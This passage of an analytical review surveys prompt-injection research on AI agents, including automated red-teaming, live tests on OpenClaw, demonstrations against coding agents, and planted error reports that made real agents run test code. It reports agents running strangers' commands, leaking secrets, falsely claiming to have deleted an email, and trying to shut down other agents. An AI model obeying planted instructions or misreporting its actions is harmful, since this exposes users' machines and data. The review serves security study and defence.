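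*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when programmed rules did. *AgentCanary* (2026), which lets agents act in working software environments, reports success rates of 24.9% to 37.0% for three openly available models under one style of attack.

### Human and automated red teams

Automated attackers have improved quickly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections by pitting it against defender models that were training at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when its planted text caused the harmful action, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the corresponding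 stage of training one of its main models.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI took scenarios from Gray Swan's competition and replaced the participants' text with text written by models. All the attacks targeted GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants when it could not test its attacks first. It did considerably better when it could try them on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still.

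The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the humans. Participants divided their efforts among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 was added partway through, so many of their attacks may not have targeted it. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models and could practise on the target. But the result is good evidence that a model can now match or beat most people at writing an attack for a scenario somebody else has chosen.

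The comparison is weaker evidence about skill at choosing the scenario. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The comparison could not measure this advantage, because the organisers had already decided where the planted text would go and what harm it should cause. A human attacker free to choose the scenario might notice that an agent reads a file nobody thought of as outside material, or that two harmless features become dangerous together.

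In OpenAI's early experiments, an automated attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of methods. Training against many different defenders made its attacks more varied. Automated attackers and humans sometimes find similar methods. One method that Wallace and colleagues present as their model's own discovery closely resembles the most successful of 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human competition.

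Some evidence suggests that automated attackers can do more than fill in a fixed slot. OpenAI gave GPT-Red ten tasks in which it had to make a version of Codex leak data. GPT-Red could choose which task to attack next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. OpenAI chose the goals and supplied the equipment, so the result shows persistence more than independent discovery.

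The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the Gray Swan results. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI argues for continuing to use people because competitions imitate adaptive attackers better than a fixed list of attacks does, especially when models already resist the well-known attacks.

Human attackers vary widely in skill, however. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five models on 43 attacks that people had planted on GitHub, using simulated tools and one response per attack. Four of the models never followed the attackers' instructions. The fifth, a small and fast model, followed them in about one case in five. Claude Sonnet gave no answer in 16 of its 43 runs and Claude Opus gave none in 22, which accounts for some of the apparent resistance. The attacks were still much less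 effective than the best ones from the competition, so prize competitions are a better guide to what skilled attackers could do than to what most attackers are doing now.

### How quickly the results age

Fixed attacks can stop working within months, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones. Wallace and colleagues ran the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, and none succeeded. But when GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, slightly under 4% of its attempts against the same model succeeded.

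Attack success rates can differ greatly between versions of a model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. AIShellJack's results are older still, since Liu and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025 in editors that have changed many times since. Their rates should not be read as current estimates for Cursor or Copilot.

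A careful benchmark can take longer to build than a model stays current. DTap took about 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months. Its attacks are easy to replay on new models, but they were developed against GPT-5.1. To keep the test equally hard, the researchers would have to let the attacking agent practise on each new model.

Developers also train their models on material similar to the tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection trained its Beam model partly on tasks from Gray Swan that included prompt injections. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes a good score on similar attacks weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones. Reflection also ran its own versions of two public benchmarks in its own agent software, and warns that the scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

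Dziemian and colleagues tried to slow this process by publishing only 95 of their successful attacks, all against an openly available Qwen model and none effective against the closed models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and planned to add new scenarios and models every quarter. Withholding the other attacks keeps them away from criminals and out of most developers' training data, but it also makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

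An old result can still be relevant to agents that use old models. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* notes that small, fast models are the natural choice for agents that run whenever somebody posts a new issue on a software project. Those agents read text from strangers and may use the kind of model that obeyed the planted instructions in one case out of five.

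## Tests on live agents set up by researchers

When an agent runs on a real machine, researchers can check an attack's effects directly instead of relying on the agent's report, which can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that said it had deleted a confidential email. It had only wiped its own mail set-up, and its owner found the email still in the account on the provider's website.

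A live test includes the software that carries messages to the model from a source such as a chat group. Simulations often leave this software out, so they can miss mistakes in it. One such mistake probably explains the highest success rates in *LivePI*, the most detailed live test so far.

### How LivePI worked

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to a model of their choice. They installed it on a rented server with a command-execution tool, web access, a small cryptocurrency wallet, and working accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Before each run, they restored an invented user's files to the server, including a bank statement and a wallet key. The server had an ordinary firewall and automatic security updates that an attack could switch off.

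Each attack had one of five goals:

- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider
- switch off the firewall and automatic updates, then confirm by email
- download the attacker's script and run it
- email a summary of the user's recent messages to an outsider
- transfer a small sum from the wallet

The attacks arrived through seven channels: the three chat services, email, a to-do list saved on the machine, a tutorial on a public web page, and links to code repositories. For email, the to-do list and the tutorial, the researchers combined the five goals with ten ways of presenting the attack, which made 50 cases per channel. Each chat service had five cases and the repositories had four, bringing the total to 169.

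The researchers chose the ten presentations from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs. If they kept the ones that worked best, the results would overstate how well typical prewritten attacks work. But they did not revise the attacks to suit each model, as a determined attacker would.

### Results by channel

The researchers ran all 169 cases with each of five models:

| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | To-do list (50) | Web tutorial (50) | Repository links (4) | All channels (169) |
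|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 29.6% |

The models differed widely in ways the overall rates don't show. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 used group chats and two used repositories. In the 150 cases that used email, the to-do list or the tutorial, one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

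The email cases are the closest to the small firm's inbox agent. The user asked the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and the attacker's email was already in the inbox. Across the five models, 23 of 250 email attacks succeeded (9%), ten of them against GPT-5.3-Codex. One succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a true success rate between almost zero and about 11%.

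The to-do list worked better than email against every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The user had asked the agent to complete the items on the list in order, so a planted item looked like part of the task. But the user had also asked the agent to follow the tutorial's steps, and the tutorial attacks failed every time against four of the models. Perhaps those models were more likely to follow instructions from a file on the user's machine than from a web page.

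### From an email to a command

Zhao and colleagues report success rates by channel but not by goal, so they give no figure for how often an email led an agent to run the attacker's script. For chat, the number can be worked out. Each of the three chat services had one test case for each goal, and every chat attack succeeded, so all five models must have downloaded and run the script when attacked through each service. That makes 15 end-to-end successes in which a stranger's message led an agent to run the stranger's code on a real server.

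Ten of the 50 email cases aimed to make the agent run the script. Only one email attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, so that model ran the script in at most one case. Ten succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, and these could include anywhere from none to all ten of the script cases.

The other four goals also tended to involve commands. The agent could start its email and wallet programs through the command-execution tool, and turning off the firewall meant changing the server's settings. So most of the successful emails probably made the agent run some command for the attacker's benefit, even if the attacker had not chosen the exact command.

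### Why the group-chat attacks always worked

By default, OpenClaw let any member of a chat group message the agent. Zhao and colleagues read its code and found that it passed these messages to the model under the same label as the owner's requests, so the model had little basis for distinguishing them. OpenClaw labeled emails, files and web pages differently, as tool results.

The attackers addressed the agent and openly asked for the harmful action, which worked even from an account that the owner had never approved for private messages. The message itself triggered the agent, so the attackers did not have to wait for the owner to ask about the group. The failure is closer to a missing access check than to a model mistaking data for instructions.

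The researchers call the label one main cause, but they did not rerun the attacks with the correct label, so it is unclear how many would have failed. The 100% rate comes from one version of OpenClaw, from March 2026, with its default group setting, so it is not an estimate for chat agents in general.

### Why the repository result is weak evidence

In the repository attacks, the harmful instructions were ordinary program code in a software package, and they ran when the agent installed or loaded it. Unlike in the other attacks, the model did not have to follow any planted text. It only had to use a stranger's package during a coding task, which programmers without agents also do.

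Four cases are too few to give a precise rate. Zhao and colleagues also used the same package design in all four, with different harmful code inside, so the cases are close to one test repeated four times.

### Emails that seem to come from colleagues

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, found much higher success rates for email. They also used OpenClaw, with 120 cases set in five invented workplaces, such as a law office and a hospital administration. Emails succeeded in 45% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of five models, and in 75% against GPT-5.1, the least resistant. Across all channels, the rates ranged from 40% to 75%.

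The agents worked on fresh rented machines with real files and commands, but the researchers intercepted every action directed at the outside world, so emails the agents tried to send were never delivered. The test was therefore less live than *LivePI*, but more live than a simulation in which a model generates the tools' responses.

The two email results differ partly because of who appeared to send the emails. In *LivePI* the emails came from outside, whereas Wei et al. made theirs look like messages from the user's colleagues. A real outsider would first have to imitate a colleague convincingly or take over the colleague's account. In eight data-theft cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets, but it leaked 19 when Wei et al. replaced the colleagues' names with job titles.

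The attacks were also better prepared. The researchers revised them repeatedly against leading models, and the agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encountered one. In a smaller test with eight financial cases, shortening the conversation from 64 turns to ten lowered the attacks' success rate from 77.5% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 95% to 75% for GPT-5.1. Short tests may therefore understate the risk to agents in long conversations.

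These rates measure the mishandling of information more than the running of commands, since an attack could count as a success if the agent put confidential data or a false figure into a draft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the cases where that was the goal, but it never forwarded a password or key and never carried out a destructive action. GPT-5.1 forwarded credentials and carried out destructive actions in at least 60% of the relevant cases for each. None of the five kinds of harm in *ClawSafety* was simply running a command of the attacker's choice, so it doesn't provide the figure missing from *LivePI*.

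Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent programs. Attacks succeeded 48.6% of the time in one, Nanobot, compared with 40.0% in OpenClaw. The researchers conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and software, and the group-chat flaw in *LivePI* supports this. Their own comparison is weaker evidence, because the choice of cases may account for some of the difference. The OpenClaw results used 40 cases per channel, while the percentages for the other two programs are consistent with 24.

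### Attacks on what the agent remembers

OpenClaw keeps notes about its user, rules for its behaviour and skills in files that it loads at the start of every session. An attacker who changes these files can influence the agent in later sessions, after the original message has gone. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested this on a live agent with access to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They confirmed the results from outside the agent, for example by checking whether an email had arrived or Stripe had recorded a refund.

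The agent carried out harmful actions with its files unaltered in 10.0% to 36.7% of trials, depending on the model. After the researchers altered one type of file, it did so in 33.1% to 89.2% of trials. They counted an attack as failed if the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, so these figures cover only actions it took without asking.

The researchers gave the attackers in this test a large advantage by installing the harmful skills themselves and making the other changes by prompting the agent directly. They showed how much damage an altered file can do, but not how often an outsider's email could alter one.

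*AutoRedClaw* covers both steps, planting the change and later triggering it, with attacks that an automated system developed. On OpenClaw, the average success rate was above 60% for each step. The much lower rates for email in *LivePI* may therefore be partly due to its fixed list of attacks, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

### Two weeks of open-ended attacks

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and unrestricted use of a command-execution tool on isolated cloud machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in detail. They give no success rates because they wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and one example of a failure is enough for that.

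In the case most relevant to commands, people who did not own the two Claude agents asked them to run commands on their machines. As in the *LivePI* chat groups, a direct request from a stranger could be enough. Without involving their owner, the agents complied with most of the requests, which included listing, creating and transferring files. They refused mainly when a request looked obviously suspicious.

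Another case was a true indirect injection. A researcher persuaded an agent to keep a link to a shared document of rules that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher changed the rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. The attack needed more than the planted text, though, because the researcher had to remind the agent to consult the document.

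Many attempts failed. One agent refused a whole series of disguised instructions, including more than 14 variations of a single approach. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, and that agent then deleted its own saved files on request. The two Claude agents had the same model and the same owner, but when a researcher asked both to move a file, one did it and the other refused.

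The study by Shapira and colleagues is good evidence that a live agent may run commands for someone who has no right to give them. Its cases don't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not record every failed attempt.

### Strangers emailing a live agent

In early 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, invited the public to attack an OpenClaw agent by email. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets. The rules on the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), allowed any prompt injection in an email but no other attack. The first person to extract the secrets would win a prize, which sponsors eventually raised to $1,000.

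The agent was technically able to send the secrets to anyone. Its only protection was a short set of instructions not to reveal them, not to run commands from emails, and not to reply without its owner's approval. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days and no leaks. Willison (2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, all of which had failed.

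The 6,000 attempts were neither independent nor similar in quality. If they had been both, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05% per email. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like more attacks of the same kind, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. An agent handling ordinary mail, with one attack among hundreds of real messages, would not have that warning.

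The participants also got almost no feedback, because the agent replied only if an attack succeeded. Unlike the attackers in Gray Swan's competition, they could not learn from its refusals. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous than the people who sent twenty versions of an attack at once.

The challenge is still the largest published test of a live agent's inbox, and its result fits the low success rate of email attacks on the same model in *LivePI*. However, it counted leaked secrets rather than commands the agent ran. The figures come from the organiser, and the public log shows each email's sender and time but not its contents, so outsiders cannot judge how good the attacks were. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against using an agent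 where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### What the researchers still choose

Strangers wrote the messages in Irarrázaval's challenge. In the other tests, the researchers wrote both the attack and the user's request, so they could design each to suit the other. In *LivePI*, for example, the user asks about the five latest emails when one of them is an attack, and opens a to-do list that the attacker has altered. Real users will make other requests, some of which would never lead the agent to the planted text and some of which may suit an attacker better.

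The researchers also decided what the agents could do. Zhao and colleagues gave one agent an inbox, a wallet and a command-execution tool. A careful owner would separate these or require approval for each payment. But Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on a personal computer where it is installed. Their own agents had less access, because each ran on a separate machine with only the accounts the researchers gave it.

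## Demonstrations on shipped products

A proof of concept has to succeed only once to show that an attack can pass every stage of the chain against a particular version and configuration of a product. The developer then has a specific weakness to fix, and users can check whether their own set-up is similar.

A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works, because researchers seldom report how many times they tried. If an attack works 2% of the time, a researcher who tries it 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A video of that success would look the same as a video of an attack that works every time. A demonstration also doesn't show whether any criminal uses the attack, or whether it works on other people's machines, which the security company Tenet has tested directly.

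### Three ordinary requests

In three well-known demonstrations, the user made an ordinary request and the agent came across the attacker's material while carrying out that request. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe their attack on Claude Code for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty program for AI systems. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes "Friendly Fire", a 2026 attack on Claude Code and Codex. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* covers tests of the code editor Cursor that NVIDIA researchers presented in August 2025.

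| Test | User's request | Approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN, Claude Code | Get a newly copied project running | Not stated | The attacker gained remote control of the machine |
| AI Now, Claude Code and Codex | Test the security of a software library | Automatic, with a second model as reviewer | The agent ran the attacker's program |
| NVIDIA, Cursor, first attempt | Help with a project's open issues | Automatic | The agent warned the user and refused |
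| NVIDIA, Cursor, second attempt | Review proposed changes to a project | Automatic | The attacker gained remote control of the machine |

None of the three accounts gives a success rate or a reply from the product's developer.

In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code hit an error while setting up the project and followed the project's instructions for fixing it, which ran the attacker's command. The attacker then had the same rights as the developer, including access to any keys stored in the session. Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command. They don't say whether the agent asked the user to approve the earlier, harmless-looking steps, so developers who use approval prompts can't tell from this account how exposed they are.

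The attacker also needs the developer to choose the malicious project. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that a link in a job posting, a tutorial or a chat message would be enough, which is plausible because developers often try out strangers' projects. But a programmer working without an agent might well have followed the same set-up instructions. The demonstration did not test this, so it is unclear how much the agent added to the risk.

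AI Now's attack more clearly shows a failure of the agent's judgement. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, researchers at the institute, added files to a copy of a real open-source library and asked the agent to test its security. The agent concluded that the attacker's program was part of the security check and ran it. A user who asks for a security review already suspects the code could be harmful, so running an unknown program from it on the same machine risks the harm the review was meant to prevent.

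The researchers used standard installations without add-ons. They wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 detected something odd about the added files but still ran the program. The AI Now Institute reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success", so the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of failures.

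For the Cursor tests, NVIDIA's researchers created a fake software library and attacked an imagined maintainer. They first planted instructions in an issue. An experimental agent from Anthropic followed them, but Cursor recognised an attempt to download and run outside code. The researchers then proposed a change that added a new package to the project. When the user asked for a review, Cursor installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the attacker's code.

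A benchmark that used only the planted issue would have wrongly recorded Cursor as safe. One success in two attempts doesn't mean a 50% success rate either, because the researchers designed the second attack after seeing why the first had failed. The researchers also assumed in both attempts that Cursor could run commands without asking. With approval prompts on, users could have refused the installation, although many might have accepted it as a normal part of testing.

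### A demonstration beside a measured rate

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex, in the versions available on 17 July 2026, with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in automatic mode. But AI Now had made Sonnet 5 run an attacker's program in the same mode that summer.

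Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how the agents handled a set of prepared scenarios, while AI Now built an attack around a single situation. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% among similar scenarios, and a determined attacker would look for the ones where the attack works. Willison (2026) reports that in August the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated another attack on automatic mode and claimed that it worked 80% of the time.

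### Are such agents fit for safety-critical use?

The AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are "not fit for purpose" in safety-critical and national security work. It argues that language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, so better models will not remove the flaw. Requiring a person to approve each action would remove much of the reason for using an agent, and people who see many approval prompts stop paying attention to them. The institute therefore advises against letting any agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems.

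The usual reply is that isolating untrusted code is a known precaution. In 2025, NVIDIA advised developers to run fully autonomous agents on separate virtual machines with little access to the network or to company data. Anthropic had attached a similar warning to the experimental agent that NVIDIA tested. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) points out that Anthropic's sandboxing guidance also recommends isolating files and networks. Willison agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. On this view, AI Now demonstrated the danger of relying on automatic approval where isolation was needed.

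AI Now answers that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two that researchers found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. Once an attacker's program is running inside a sandbox, it can try to escape. This objection is fair, but Milanov and Khlaaf stopped when their program ran and did not attempt an escape. Escaping would add another stage to the attack chain, and Friendly Fire does not show how often attackers would succeed at it.

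Isolation also cannot make the agent's conclusions in a security review reliable, even if it protects the computer. An agent misled by planted text may report that harmful code is safe, and somebody may then install that code on an important system. AI Now warns against using an agent's output to inform safety-critical decisions if the agent reads untrusted data.

Friendly Fire is good evidence against reviewing strangers' code with automatic approval on an ordinary work computer. The wider claim about safety-critical use rests mainly on the argument about data and instructions. David C concluded from that argument only that developers should limit the privileges of agents that read outside material.

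### An attack that needs no persuasion

Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the security company AIR disclosed on 17 September 2026, affected plugins, which are add-ons that users install to give an agent new abilities. A plugin marketplace can review one version of a plugin and tell agents to install exactly that version. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) never checked that the code they had installed was the reviewed version. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, which then ran with the user's permissions. Friendly Fire worked because a model misjudged what it read, but this attack did not involve the model's judgement.

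AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything when it happens. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so a plugin that was harmless when installed could become malicious later. However, the victim must already have a plugin whose repository the attacker controls. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw, and AIR does not report that anyone attacked them.

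Unlike a prompt injection, an attack on a flaw of this kind doesn't depend on whether the model obeys, so it should work almost every time on a vulnerable version and fail once the developer fixes the flaw. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line of code that makes the agent compare the installed code with the reviewed version and stop if they differ. Developers have no equivalent check for whether a model has misjudged a document. AI Now's attack worked on versions of Claude Code released after Anthropic had fixed Plugin4Shell.

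The 0DIN attack and NVIDIA's successful attack fall somewhere between. Each agent chose to run a set-up step or install a package, which are routine parts of programming, and ordinary code then did the harm. Training a model to ignore planted instructions might not stop such attacks, because the agent often needs to take the same steps to do what its user asked. Zhao and colleagues' repository tests in *LivePI* also relied on routine steps like these.

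### The October 2026 malware report

In late October 2026, TechRadar published Fadilpašić's article *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The report it is based on covers both an attack and a demonstration, and malware ran only in the demonstration.

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, describes an attack on a customer's computer in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. A coding agent followed a planted instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder and tried to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the installation before any code ran, so the attack got as far as a proposed command but did not succeed end to end.

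Forever then reproduced the attack on an isolated virtual machine, where Codex ran the malware. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Most of these used a harmless stand-in program, and Forever ran the real malicious package only once. A different file that Forever wrote for Claude Code made the agent leak a login token in about half of the tests. The headline's plural "agents" is misleading because only Codex ran malware, and it did so in a test.

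The attempt on the customer's machine is better evidence of real use than any of the three demonstrations, because the package belongs to a malware campaign that other security companies had already documented. But Forever could not find out how the file got into the folder. The company showed that a web page could have put it there, and reporters at BleepingComputer confirmed this with a harmless file, but neither test establishes that this happened to the customer. It is also unclear what the malware would have done if the installation had gone ahead. Marc David notes that the campaign delivers malware for Windows, while the planted file used a feature of macOS.

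The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers do this. Those customers are companies, so the figure could be much lower for individual developers. Nobody outside Forever has checked the figure.

### A demonstration in an incident count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI and labels each event as an incident or a hazard. Its entry for the 0DIN demonstration, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, labels the event an "AI Incident". The entry's explanation refers to "direct harm to developers" and "potential unauthorized access" in one sentence. An AI system generated the label and the explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official views.

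Nobody outside 0DIN had lost data or control of a computer, so "hazard" would have been the better label. Anyone who uses the monitor's incidents to estimate how often attackers hijack agents would count this demonstration the same as a real attack, such as the one involving the coding agent Cline. News coverage can make the problem worse, because one demonstration may produce many articles. To avoid such errors, the person counting has to check whose machine ran the command and whether its owner had agreed to the test.

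### Disclosure and patching

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the developer privately and publish the details later, to give the developer time to release a fix. AIR built its Plugin4Shell demonstrations in May 2026, reported the flaw in June and published it in September. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents. Constantin reported on 21 September that Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Where a fix exists, users remain exposed until they install it.

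Developers can sometimes block part of a prompt injection attack with a patch. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw, fixed by Anthropic in June 2025, that let planted text make the agent leak sensitive information, such as access keys, without the user's approval. Such a fix can close one way for information to leave the machine, but other planted text may still mislead the model.

Friendly Fire had no such route to a patch, because the attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. AI Now contacted the companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. The institute published its test files with a harmless program in place of the malicious one, and offered the original to AI companies and researchers on request. Forever argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have nothing to patch in its case either, since agents are supposed to follow instruction files in the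 folder where they start. Users therefore cannot rely on a version number to tell whether these attacks have been fixed.

Demonstrations also go out of date when a product changes for other reasons. After AI Now's tests, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic approval had become the default on several of its plans. More users therefore meet one of the attack's starting conditions, although newer models may be better at resisting it. Anthropic reports that automatic approval did at least as well as manual review in all its safety tests.

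NVIDIA's tests of Cursor are more than a year old, and both the editor and the models it uses have changed since then. Hall and Engelbrecht do not name the version of Claude Code or the model behind the 0DIN result, so the only way to find out whether their attack still works is to try it again.

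## Tests on agents run by real organisations

In 2026, two groups of security researchers got harmless test code to run on computers operated by other organisations. The code contacted the researchers' server when it ran, and each call-back was a sign that an attack had worked. Unlike in live tests and product demonstrations, the researchers did not choose the agent, set its permissions or write the user's request. This method records only successes, because an agent that ignores the code or never comes across it sends nothing back.

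### Planted error reports

Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, ran the larger study and named the attack "agentjacking". An outsider sends a fake error report to the service that collects a company's software errors. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix those errors, the agent reads the report and runs the command recommended in it.

Tenet Security's tests used Sentry, a service that collects crash reports. Programs on users' devices need to send these reports, so Sentry accepts them from anyone who has a project's key, and many companies publish that key in their websites' code. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on planted reports "in controlled testing".

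Tenet counted an organisation as exposed if it had found that organisation's working key. An outsider could use the key to place a message there, but this is only the first stage of the attack chain. The organisation might not use coding agents, might not have connected them to Sentry, or might check every command. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) reports that only 71 of the 2,388 organisations were among the million most popular websites, so most were probably small. Yet the article's headline describes one fake report hijacking agents "across 2,388 organizations".

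The number of agents that ran Tenet's code is much stronger evidence. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran it, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. "Controlled" therefore seems to mean that the code was harmless, not that the tests took place in a laboratory. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports more than 100 cases in which an agent ran the code, so the number of organisations would be lower if some had several cases.

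### What the 85% covers

Three press articles report that the attack succeeded 85% of the time, but they disagree about what Tenet measured. Callahan attributes the figure to controlled testing of Claude Code alone, and treats the 100 or more agents as a separate result. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also describes controlled tests, but of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* presents the 85% alongside tests on more than 100 "real-world targets". None of the three articles gives the number of attempts, and the opening summary of Tenet's report gives no success rate.

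The figure more likely comes from Tenet's own machines. Tenet could count the outside agents that called back, but it had no obvious way to count those that read the report and did nothing. The software company Pinggy writes on its blog that most of the failures were agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Tenet would normally have had to watch the agents to know that.

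The success rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many agents read a planted report. If 118 agents read one and 100 ran the command, the rate was 85%. If an agent at each of the 2,388 exposed organisations read one, the same 100 successes would be a rate of about 4%. Some planted reports may have gone unread because no developer asked an agent about them.

The 85% figure is surprisingly high, even for a laboratory result. In Shah's *LogJack* tests, which also planted instructions in error logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced the attacker's exact command in 160 trials. Tenet made its reports look like Sentry's own advice, which may explain part of the difference. The agent software may also have mattered, and the press accounts do not name the models Tenet tested.

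Tenet also found that agents ran the command even when they had detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data. Irarrázaval's email agent had similar instructions as its only protection and withstood about 6,000 attempts. The user's request may explain the difference. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to act on the error report, so a command recommended there looks like part of the job, while a command in a stranger's email is more obviously out of place.

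Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) says the company launched its product on 17 June, eight days after the date on Tenet's own report. The product is meant to stop harmful actions before they reach a customer's systems, and Tenet's report concludes that an agent's "runtime" is the only place left to catch the attack. This is no reason to dismiss the call-backs, but Tenet is the only source for the counts.

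### Sentry's response

Accounts of Sentry's response also rely on Tenet. Tenet reported the attack on 3 June 2026. Callahan writes that Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Pinggy's explanation is that genuine error messages often contain pieces of code, so Sentry cannot reliably pick out the malicious ones. HEAL Security adds that Sentry looked to AI model developers for a solution.

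Sentry did add a filter that blocks specific text from Tenet's test. It would stop someone from repeating the test unchanged, but an attacker could write a different message. The filter may also have lowered Tenet's count. According to Hackread, the test period ended on 17 June, so if Tenet kept using the same text, Sentry would have blocked the later reports.

Tenet agrees with Sentry that the main weakness is how agents handle what their tools return. But Sentry supplies the connection through which agents read the error reports, so it could label the parts of a report that an outsider can write, although such labels cannot rule out attacks.

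### The August follow-up

Tenet presented a related attack, "ghostjacking", at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. It targeted agents that read records from Sentry, Cloudflare (which carries and filters web traffic) and Datadog (which monitors software). In the Cloudflare version, the firewall blocked the attacker's request but kept its text in a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the log, the agent followed the planted text and pointed the company's web domain at the attacker.

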